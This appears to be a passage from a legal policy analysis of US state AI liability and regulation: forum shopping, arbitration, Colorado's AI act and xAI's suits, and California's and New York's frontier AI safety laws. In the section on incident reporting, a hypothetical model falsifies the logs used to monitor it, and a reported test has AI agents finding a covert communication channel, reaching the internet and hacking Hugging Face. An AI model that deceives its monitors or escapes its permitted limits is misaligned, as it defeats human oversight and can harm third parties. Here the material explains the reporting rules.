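Developers can also choose a court before anyone is hurt, by naming it in their terms of use. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American users sent most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Users could opt out within 30 days of opening an account. The terms required remaining disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts under California law. Some plaintiffs who seem to have been forum shopping in San Francisco may therefore have sued there only because the contract required it.

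Arbitration clauses are unusually hard to escape by changing courts, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires both state and federal judges to enforce valid ones. But a clause normally binds only people who accepted it, and the families or estates of Suzanne Adams and the Tumbler Ridge victims sued over what ChatGPT had told someone else. A minor can usually cancel a contract, and California courts often let a family pursue its own wrongful-death claim when only the person who died signed the arbitration agreement. A user's promise to arbitrate also does not bind a state attorney general.

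Companies still try to move claims into arbitration despite these limits. A Texas mother who testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 as Jane Doe said that Character.AI had pushed her claim into arbitration based on terms her son had accepted at 15. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that, in an antitrust case, a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration.

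### A $10 million injury in Texas

Suppose a woman in Houston follows advice from a California developer's chatbot and suffers harm that a jury values at $10 million. The jury finds the developer liable but also blames her for ignoring warnings and other advice. OpenAI raised this kind of defence in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, which blamed Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT.

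California has followed pure comparative fault since its supreme court decided Li v. Yellow Cab (1975). Under this rule, courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of the blame, however large. Texas courts also reduce damages by the claimant's share, but a claimant whose share is greater than 50 percent recovers nothing under section 33.001 of the state's Civil Practice and Remedies Code.

| Her share of the fault | Award under California's rule | Award under Texas's rule |
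|---|---|---|
| 45% | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 51% | $4.9 million | Nothing |
| 55% | $4.5 million | Nothing |

She will not know the jury's figure when she files. If she thinks 45 and 55 percent are equally likely, and assumes she can prove the developer liable, she can expect to recover an average of $5 million under California's rule and $2.75 million under Texas's. The difference is easily large enough to influence where she sues, so it would meet the first condition drawn from Hanna. Time limits don't favor either state, since both ordinarily allow two years for injury claims.

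Changing courts helps the woman only if the new court applies the other rule. A Texas judge would weigh each state's connections to the dispute. The developer designed the chatbot in California, but she lives in Texas, used it there and was hurt there. The judge would very probably apply the Texas rule, and with 55 percent of the fault she would get nothing.

A California judge would ask which state has a real interest in the issue and, if both do, which state's policy would be harmed more by being set aside. Two California Supreme Court decisions support opposite results.

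Hurtado v. Superior Court (1974) concerned a Mexican man killed by a driver in California. Mexican law would have limited his family's damages to less than $2,000. The court applied California law, reasoning that Mexico's limit was meant to protect Mexican defendants from heavy awards, and these defendants were Californians. By the same reasoning, Texas gains nothing by denying damages to a Texan to protect a Californian company.

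McCann v. Foster Wheeler (2010) favours the developer. A man exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma later moved to California and fell ill. Oklahoma law barred his claim because too many years had passed since the equipment was installed. The court applied that law even though the manufacturer was from New York, because Oklahoma had an interest in setting the liability of everyone who did business there, including out-of-state companies. Texas could claim the same interest over companies that offer chatbots to Texans.

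McCann is more recent and its facts are closer on where the injury began, but the manufacturer in that case had not designed its product in California. A California judge could reasonably rule either way. The developer's own contract might also help the claimant. In Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court (1992), the California Supreme Court held that a clause choosing the law for a contract also covered related injury claims. A user whose terms name California law could cite that ruling to ask for California's fault rule, though Texas courts have tended to read such clauses more narrowly.

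So the choice of court could be worth $4.5 million to her, and premise 3 holds for at least some chatbot injuries, but not all. If she were 45 percent at fault, she would receive the same award under either state's fault rule. And if a California judge applied the Texas rule, she would gain nothing on this issue by suing in San Francisco.

The unfairness also differs from the one in Erie. If California law did follow the developer, the Texan would recover what a Californian with the same injury recovers. But her neighbour in Houston, with the same injury and the same 55 percent share of the fault, would get nothing if he had used a Texas company's chatbot, because he would normally have to sue in Texas, under Texas law. The Californian developer could also complain that it would pay $4.5 million for an injury that would cost a Texan competitor nothing.

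Neither a federal rule on AI liability nor a federal choice-of-law rule would remove the differences between countries' laws. Canada's Supreme Court has limited awards for pain and suffering since 1978. The Tumbler Ridge families would still have that reason to sue in San Francisco even if every American state had the same law, though OpenAI could ask the judge to leave the dispute to a Canadian court.

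### How AI disputes end in federal court

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) gathered 559 federal opinions issued between 2006 and 2026 in disputes involving AI. They found that threshold questions such as standing and arbitration often ended claims before a judge considered the harm. They give no count of how often this happened because they analyzed the parties' arguments qualitatively. They used GPT-5 to classify most of the opinions.

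Yu and Hutson's finding fits some chatbot suits better than others. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. A family whose child has died can do that easily, but a parent who complains that a company collected a child's data may struggle. A class action on that subject reached the federal court in San Francisco in October 2026. Only 38 of the 559 opinions fell under what Yu and Hutson call harmful conduct, the category nearest to the chatbot deaths. Their collection leaves out state courts, so it misses cases like Raine, and it provides little information about suits that settle without a written decision.

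Standing is still one of the larger differences between federal and state courts that Erie did not remove. The federal requirement comes from the Constitution's limits on federal courts, so state courts need not follow it, and some will hear claims that a federal judge would have to turn away. A federal duty of care for AI developers would leave this difference in place, because Congress cannot let a federal court hear a suit by a plaintiff who has suffered no concrete injury.

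Yu and Hutson also observe that disputes over personal jurisdiction can decide the outcome, particularly when an AI service operates across borders and the parties disagree about where the harm occurred. This is less of a problem for American users suing an American developer, because they can always sue in the developer's home state.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development), which would create a federal liability rule for AI. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

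The bill defines AI systems as products, which would settle nationwide a question that Conway answered provisionally in one lawsuit. An injured person could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, failing to warn of a danger, breaking an express promise about the system, or supplying it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Deployers could be liable too, mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue.

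Durbin and Hawley's bill would set a federal floor, displacing state law only where the two conflict and letting states keep or pass stronger protections. The woman in Houston would have a federal claim as well as her Texas one, and Texas's 50 percent bar would not apply to the federal claim unless federal law adopted it. If federal judges simply reduced damages by her share of the fault, she would get $4.5 million in either state and could sue in Texas.

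A federal floor would raise state protections that fall below it but let states offer more. If California gave injured users more than the federal rule did, plaintiffs would still have a reason to seek out California law. A federal ceiling would remove that reason by taking the extra protection away from Californians.

The bill would also give both sides a new choice between state and federal court. A defendant can ordinarily remove a federal claim to federal court even when it is sued in its home state, so a California developer could move such a claim from San Francisco's state court to the federal one. A plaintiff who wanted to stay in state court could leave out the federal claim and rely on state law alone, much as Florida did when it disclaimed any claim under the children's privacy statute. She would give up less by doing this if the state's law offered her more.

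## Colorado's AI law and xAI's challenge to it: a statute that follows the resident, not the court

Colorado's AI act governs AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its duties depend on whom a decision affects, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so an injured person cannot recover more under it by choosing where to sue. A Texan hurt by a chatbot, by contrast, may recover more by suing in California, because she brings the claim herself and the two states' courts may apply different laws to it. Supporters of a national standard object to Colorado's act more than to almost any other state AI law, and the developer xAI has asked a federal court to strike it down. The act is therefore a good test of premise 3, that differing state AI rules make outcomes depend on the court.

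### The 2024 act and its delays

Governor Jared Polis signed the first version, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about Colorado residents in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

Developers had to take reasonable care to protect Coloradans from "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended but unlawful differences in outcome. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they also had to document the risks for deployers, publish a summary of how they managed those risks, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably discriminated. Deployers, such as banks and employers, needed a risk-management policy and impact assessments.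 The attorney general could seek $20,000 for each violation.

Polis signed the act with reservations, warning that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. A few weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, wrote that they wanted to encourage a national framework and did not intend "to create one of 50 distinct regulatory frameworks". Weiser still said in December 2025 that he would go to court if the White House withheld federal money from Colorado because of the act. Wanting Congress to write a national rule is consistent with objecting to the loss of the state's rule before a national one exists.

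The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026 and changed nothing else. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and five weeks later Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.

### What the new act demands from January 2027

The new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on what companies must tell each other and the people they assess. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that materially influences an important decision. It no longer covers decisions about legal services.

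| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but older discrimination law still applies |
| Developer's disclosures | To deployers, the public and the attorney general | To deployers |
| Deployer's main duties | Risk policy and impact assessments | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

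Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a mortgage from a Texas lender that does business in Colorado and uses a Californian developer's scoring software. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the developer to tell the lender what the software is for, where it is unreliable, and, as far as the developer knows, what kinds of data it was trained on. The lender must tell her that it uses such software. If it turns her down, it must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. She can have factual errors in her data corrected, though not the score itself. She can also ask for a new decision by a trained person with the authority to overrule the software, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

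The act does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its use policy forbids them. xAI says that its consumer terms already ban high-stakes automated decisions about people, but that its business terms do not expressly ban them. The act therefore probably does not cover the consumer version of Grok, xAI's model, and xAI's exposure will depend mostly on how it sells Grok to businesses.

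### Draft rules and a pause in enforcement

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the explanations that rejected applicants receive and on their rights to correction and review. Weiser's department published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, which Crenshaw noted does not bind anyone later. That matters more than usual because Weiser is leaving, and Jena Griswold won the November election to succeed him (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*). Consumer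 groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked for stronger rules.

A court order gives companies more protection than the department's statement does. On 27 April 2026 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to pause xAI's case. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations of the 2024 act or its replacement. It covers violations that occur until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The wording is not limited to violations by xAI.

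xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to make that request. If Colorado adopts them on 1 January, xAI's deadline will be 29 January, and the judge will then need time to decide. The new act will therefore probably bind companies for some weeks or months before anyone can be penalised for breaking it. As of 16 November the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on xAI's claims.

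The 2024 act seems to be formally in force from 30 June 2026 until 1 January 2027, when its repeal and most of the new act's other provisions take effect. Lawyers have described its fate differently, and Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that it would never take effect. This has had little practical importance, because Weiser said he would not enforce the act over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and Chung's order kept him from enforcing it.

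### Why the choice of court does not change the duty

The Denver applicant has a right to an explanation, but a man in Houston who asks the same lender for a mortgage on a Houston house, and gets the same score from the same software, does not. He cannot get one by suing in Denver, because the act does not cover the decision about him and does not let individuals sue under it. The Denver applicant keeps her right even if the lender would prefer a Texas court.

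The attorney general might bring an enforcement case in either state or federal court in Colorado, and the lender's duty would be the same in both. Like the chatbot warning law in the invented example, this duty does not meet the first condition drawn from Hanna. The lender could avoid the duty only by ceasing to do business in Colorado.

The new act protects Colorado residents and anyone else a company doing business in Colorado assesses for an opportunity there, so a Texan who applies for a job in Denver may be covered. The duty depends on where people live and what they are applying for.

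Companies can fairly complain about this arrangement. A lender operating in thirty states may need thirty sets of notices, and a developer may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which gives that state's legislature influence over people who never elected it. Both complaints would remain even if a single court heard every case, because they concern the total cost of complying with many laws and how far one state's authority should reach. Erie has little bearing on either question.

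The act does leave some room for forum shopping in private discrimination suits. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and the new act requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer. It also voids contract terms that make either company pay for the other's discrimination. A Californian developer's contract might require an employer to pay damages for the developer's own discrimination, and name California's courts and law. A Colorado judge would refuse to enforce the payment term, but a California judge might enforce it if California law allowed it and the judge did not think Colorado's policy should prevail. Which company finally paid could then depend on the court, so premise 3 holds for this part of the act. But this dispute is about which business pays damages, not about the notices and reviews that critics of the act have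 in mind.

### xAI's six counts

xAI is a Nevada company with its head office in California and no office in Colorado. It sued Weiser in the federal court in Denver over the 2024 act, on six constitutional grounds:

1. Count I relies on the First Amendment's protection of speech. xAI says that designing Grok is a form of expression and that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change Grok's answers. It adds that the act took sides, because it exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".
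2. Count II, also under the First Amendment, attacks the disclosures, which would make xAI speak on a disputed subject.
3. Count III accuses Colorado of regulating business that takes place entirely in other states.
4. Count IV claims that the act burdened trade between states far more than it helped Coloradans.
5. Count V calls the act too vague, since it left terms such as "historical discrimination" undefined.
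6. Count VI relies on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. xAI argues that the diversity exemption rewarded companies for treating people differently by race.

xAI's two speech claims, its vagueness claim and its equal protection claim would be just as strong if all fifty states had passed Colorado's exact text, so they don't rest on a lack of uniformity. xAI could make much the same four objections if Congress had passed the text, because the Constitution limits Congress in similar ways. Anyone who agrees with xAI on these claims has a reason to want a different law, but not necessarily a uniform one.

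Count III is based on the limit on each state's authority, so it would apply even if Colorado were the only state with an AI law, though it would lose most of its practical importance if the states agreed. Only Count IV depends on differences between states, and only partly. In that count, xAI quotes White House warnings about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and compares AI to railways and highways, which need consistent rules. The rest of the count concerns the cost of altering Grok for all its users because of one state. xAI does not complain in any count that anyone can change the result by choosing a court.

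xAI will have to rewrite much of this. The new act contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the diversity exemption, so Count VI has lost its target and Count I most of its own. The objections to compelled disclosure, to Colorado's reach and to the burden on trade could survive in a narrower form, aimed at the documents developers must give deployers.

### The Justice Department joins in

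The federal government entered the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power over AI. An executive order of December 2025 had set up a task force for such litigation.

Both of the government's counts rely on equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the 2024 act made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while excusing discrimination meant to advance diversity. In its view, companies could comply only by taking race and sex into account. That argument would have the same merit against a national statute with the same wording.

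The federal government may have chosen an equal protection argument partly for procedural reasons. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an automatic right to join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is important, and the judge let it join on that basis. Still, the administration's first lawsuit against a state AI law did not include the uniformity argument that makes up most of its public case against such laws.

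### Minnesota's ban on fake nudes

xAI's second challenge to a state AI law concerns a plain prohibition. Minnesota bars companies from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photograph of an identifiable person. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation, and other reports describe that figure as a maximum. xAI sued a few days before the ban began, and its legal theories again concern free speech.

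The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported. xAI appealed. On 2 October the federal appeals court suspended enforcement during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of who will win.

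Minnesota, unlike Colorado, lets victims sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). A Minnesotan might therefore sue a California company in California, where a judge would have to decide whether the Minnesota statute applied. When the state enforces the ban, it applies to xAI in any court, but a victim's damages might depend on where she files. Even under a single statute, whether the choice of court matters can depend on who is suing and for what.

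### Pigs, trucks and the limits on one state's reach

Counts III and IV rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that applies most strictly to state laws favouring local businesses over outsiders. Under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), a court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on trade between states is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine's use against laws with national effects in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. Producers said they would have to change their farms across the country, because the cuts from one pig end up in many places. They did not claim that California favoured its own farmers. The Court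 voted five to four to uphold the dismissal of their suit.

All nine justices rejected the producers' broadest argument, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases the producers relied on had involved protectionism, and that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour in other states.

The justices divided over Pike. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought the producers had not described a substantial burden on interstate trade. Barrett thought they had, as did Chief Justice John Roberts and the three other dissenters, who would have let the case continue. So five justices thought the alleged burden was substantial, and six thought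 courts could weigh such burdens against benefits of this kind. The producers lost because only the four dissenters held both views.

After Ross, xAI can argue only a narrow version of Count III. It relies on a footnote in which the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with "no connection to the State". But xAI also says that Grok has many registered users in Colorado and that its customers include Colorado businesses, which is a considerable connection. xAI's better example is a clinic with no office in Colorado that uses Grok in treating a visiting Coloradan. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's regulation of bullion dealers for a similar reason, because it covered sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world. The new Colorado act largely removes this problem, because developers owe disclosures only to deployers, and a deployer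 must be doing business in Colorado.

However, the new act may have created a more serious weakness, because it exempts most health-care providers from its main duties only if they operate from a location in Colorado. A clinic in Utah that treats Coloradans by video would have to follow rules that a Denver clinic would not. Colorado might answer that it already supervises the clinics within its borders, but courts judge laws that discriminate against outsiders much more strictly than laws that only cost them money.

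Count IV would be difficult to win against the new act. Most of the act's duties involve notices, records and reviews, which a lender can handle for Coloradans without changing what it does for Texans. A judge would also have to weigh the cost of compliance against the value of an explanation to someone refused a mortgage, which is close to the comparison that three justices in Ross thought impossible. The 2024 act was more vulnerable. If xAI could have complied only by retraining a model that it offers in every state, its position would have resembled that of the pork producers, whose argument about the size of the burden drew some sympathy from five justices.

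The Court has occasionally struck down a state law because it clashed with another state's. In Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), it struck down an Illinois rule requiring trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not lawfully cross both states without changing its mudguards. xAI compares AI with railways and highways in an attempt to bring its case under decisions like this one. In Ross, though, Gorsuch treated these decisions as a separate line of cases about trucks, trains and other means of transport. A company can also show a notice only to users in Colorado far more easily than a driver can change mudguards at a border, although it could not so easily keep a separately trained model for each state.

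In Count IV, xAI names no state whose law forbids what Colorado required. When state laws don't directly conflict, a court judges each one separately, so thirty modest statutes may together weigh heavily on a company even though none is burdensome enough to strike down. Congress can address the combined burden because it can replace many state laws at once, but the case for doing so depends on how much the states' AI laws differ and how much it costs to comply with all of them.

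## California's and New York's frontier AI laws: complying with two states at once

California and New York both regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the same few companies have to obey both laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Together they show how hard it is for a developer to satisfy two large states with one model.

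### Two laws with nearly the same wording

Both laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

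The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the bill's text with text from California's law.

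Both laws require a large developer to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

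The framework has to cover the same ten topics in both states, including testing, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and must normally report every three months on the risks of using their models internally.

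| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Where the report goes | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private suits under the act | Only by employees who raise safety concerns | None |
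| Registration and fees | None | Registration every two years and a share of the office's costs |

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Premise 3 is that differing state rules make outcomes depend on the court. It fails for most of both laws because only the attorneys general can sue for these fines, and it also fails for most of Colorado's act.

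Employee suits are a possible exception. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a danger, and lets those employees sue. The RAISE Act has no such provision. A safety researcher who lost their job at a developer's New York office might therefore try to sue in California under California law. A judge would have to decide whether California's statute protects someone who works in New York, where a general whistleblower law may already apply.

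### A serious incident on a Monday

Suppose a California developer with $2 billion in revenue offers a model nationwide and also uses it to write the company's own software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. This did not happen during a test, and it makes a catastrophic cyberattack materially more likely. Nobody has been hurt. The falsification is a critical safety incident under both states' laws, which define the term in the same words.

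The developer then has up to three deadlines:

1. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both states require this, and one call could satisfy both.
2. New York's office must have a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.
3. California's Office of Emergency Services must have one by Tuesday 16 March.

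Both states' reporting forms must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can write one report by Thursday morning and send it to both offices. If it learns more later, it can amend the report in both states. A single report therefore satisfies both laws, although the developer has twelve fewer days to investigate than under California's law alone.

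New York's 72-hour period may start before Monday, however, because it can run from the moment the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the engineers had strong evidence at 5 p.m. on Friday, a cautious developer would file by 5 p.m. on Monday. New York's law also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It would not apply if the developer had built the model in California and only its staff there used it.

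The two offices could still read the same definition differently. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents with some safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

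Under both laws, a model's deception of its developer is not a reportable incident if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion would apply. They could also argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all. New York might require a report of such an incident when California did not. State and federal courts disagreed in much the same way about a single pesticide statute in the Roundup cases.

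A report to one state does not count as a report to the other. But each state can instead accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own. New York would still ask for a copy of each report.

### Duplicate, stricter and contradictory rules

Differences between state laws can burden a company in three ways. Duplicate rules impose the same duty twice. A stricter rule demands more than the other state's rule, so meeting it satisfies both. Contradictory rules are the only kind that make it impossible to comply with both states, because obeying one means breaking the other.

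The two states' safety framework requirements are mostly the same, so a developer can satisfy both by publishing one document on its website that is detailed enough for New York. The quarterly summaries are also duplicates, but the developer has to send them to two offices. If a developer breaks a promise in its framework, each state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. For a repeat violation, the maximum stays at $1 million in California but rises to $3 million in New York.

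New York's law is stricter than California's on deadlines, with a 72-hour limit, and on registration and fees. California's is stricter on whistleblowers. A company that follows the stricter rule on each point complies with both laws.

The two acts do not contradict each other. They mostly require companies to disclose information and keep their own promises, and giving one state extra information seldom breaks a duty to the other. Both acts also let a developer remove material from its published documents where another state or federal law requires it. For example, if a third state banned publishing certain details about biological weapons, the developer could leave them out.

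It is harder to say whether any two state AI laws contradict each other, because there are so many. xAI, which had good reason to look for such a pair, named none in its complaint against Colorado. Even unusual rules tend to be stricter rather than contradictory. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, note that no other state has such a ban. An employer could involve a manager in every such decision nationwide without breaking another state's law.

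State laws could directly contradict each other if, for example, one state required developers to train models to reduce differences in results between racial groups while another banned any training that took race into account. A developer could then comply with both only by offering different models in the two states or leaving one of them.

### One model for fifty states

A car maker can fit a different part to the cars it sells in California, but an AI developer usually trains one large model and serves it to every state from the same data centres. Training a second model for New York could cost a great deal, and the developer would have to test and update both.

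But much of what a user sees comes from instructions, filters, age checks and notices that developers add to the trained model and can vary by the user's location. Developers can also withdraw a service from one place, as OpenAI did in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator objected to ChatGPT. These location controls are imperfect. When the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025 because of the state's age-verification law, some people elsewhere lost access too, because their phone companies routed traffic through Mississippi. Users can also disguise their location.

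How much a state's rule affects people elsewhere depends on which part of the service it covers:

| What the state regulates | Can the developer vary it by state? |
|---|---|
| Notices and warnings | Usually, and at low cost |
| Filters, age checks and access | Usually, with some errors |
| How the developer trains the model | Only by maintaining another model |
| A model that anyone can download | Hardly at all after release |

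SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly regulate the company rather than the service its users see, so where those users live matters little. A safety framework covers the model wherever people use it. If a developer adds a safeguard to meet a commitment in its framework, users in Texas get that safeguard too. Neither state prescribes the safeguard, though, and the developer chooses its own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

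Governor Hochul said New York could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). If that meant a way to shut a model down everywhere, New York would be setting a design rule for the whole country. The RAISE Act lets the state's new AI oversight office consider further reporting and publication duties, but a design requirement would probably need new legislation.

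### Does the strictest large state set the national rule?

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" to describe how strict rules in a large market can spread, with car emissions as the leading example. A company follows the strictest rule everywhere if it cannot afford to leave the strict market and one version of its product is cheaper than several. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI, since few developers would give up California or New York.

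In practice, companies will probably adopt New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as their own deadline in both states. To meet it, a company needs staff who can recognise an incident that quickly wherever it happens, and it has little reason to run a slower system for California.

The RAISE Act shows that the strictest large state does not always set the rule. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, with a ban on releasing some models and much higher fines, but the state later gave up most of the stricter terms to match California. Hochul said the result would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted by Government Technology.

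Illinois adopted a third version in July 2026. It kept the thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk, and took its deadline and fines from New York. It also added a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, which neither state had required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template that has become "a de facto national compliance standard". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the Illinois act as part of "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly true, because the laws share most of their text but each later state has added duties.

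The states copy one another, and their additions tend to spread through companies' own practice. A developer that passes Illinois's audit will have had its nationwide safety practices checked, even if Texas never requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal one requires audits at least as rigorous. One state's addition can therefore make it harder for a federal rule to satisfy all three states.

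On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for AI verification organisations and require a state register of auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that a separate Californian regime could add to fragmentation. OpenAI supported both laws while asking Congress for mandatory national requirements. A developer may reasonably prefer a single federal rule but accept state rules in the meantime.

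It is also hard to tell how much of the leading developers' behaviour these laws caused. The California and New York legislatures both found that major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Their laws made this a legal duty, so a framework alone does not show that a state changed anything outside its borders. Better evidence would be a new practice, such as an audit that a company had never commissioned before Illinois required one.

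### What compliance costs

For a company that already obeys SB 53, New York's law adds the cost of registering, a share of the new office's expenses, a faster incident process and some extra filing. None of this requires a separate model for New York. Large developers have revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be at most about 0.2 percent of revenue. The fees are harder to predict because large developers must together cover the full cost of the office, and there may be only a few of them.

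Estimates for other state technology laws are much larger, but they cover far more businesses. In 2024 California's privacy agency estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After the agency narrowed the draft in 2025, its estimate fell to about $1.2 billion, mostly because of what it had removed. An estimate for a bill may therefore be a poor predictor of what the final law will cost.

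The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws concerns privacy. In 2022 Castro and two colleagues at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, modelled what would happen if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws. They estimated that the laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses. The result depends heavily on how much of the work of complying with one state's law also serves for another's. Most of the work overlaps for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so multiplying the cost of one law by fifty would badly overstate the burden.

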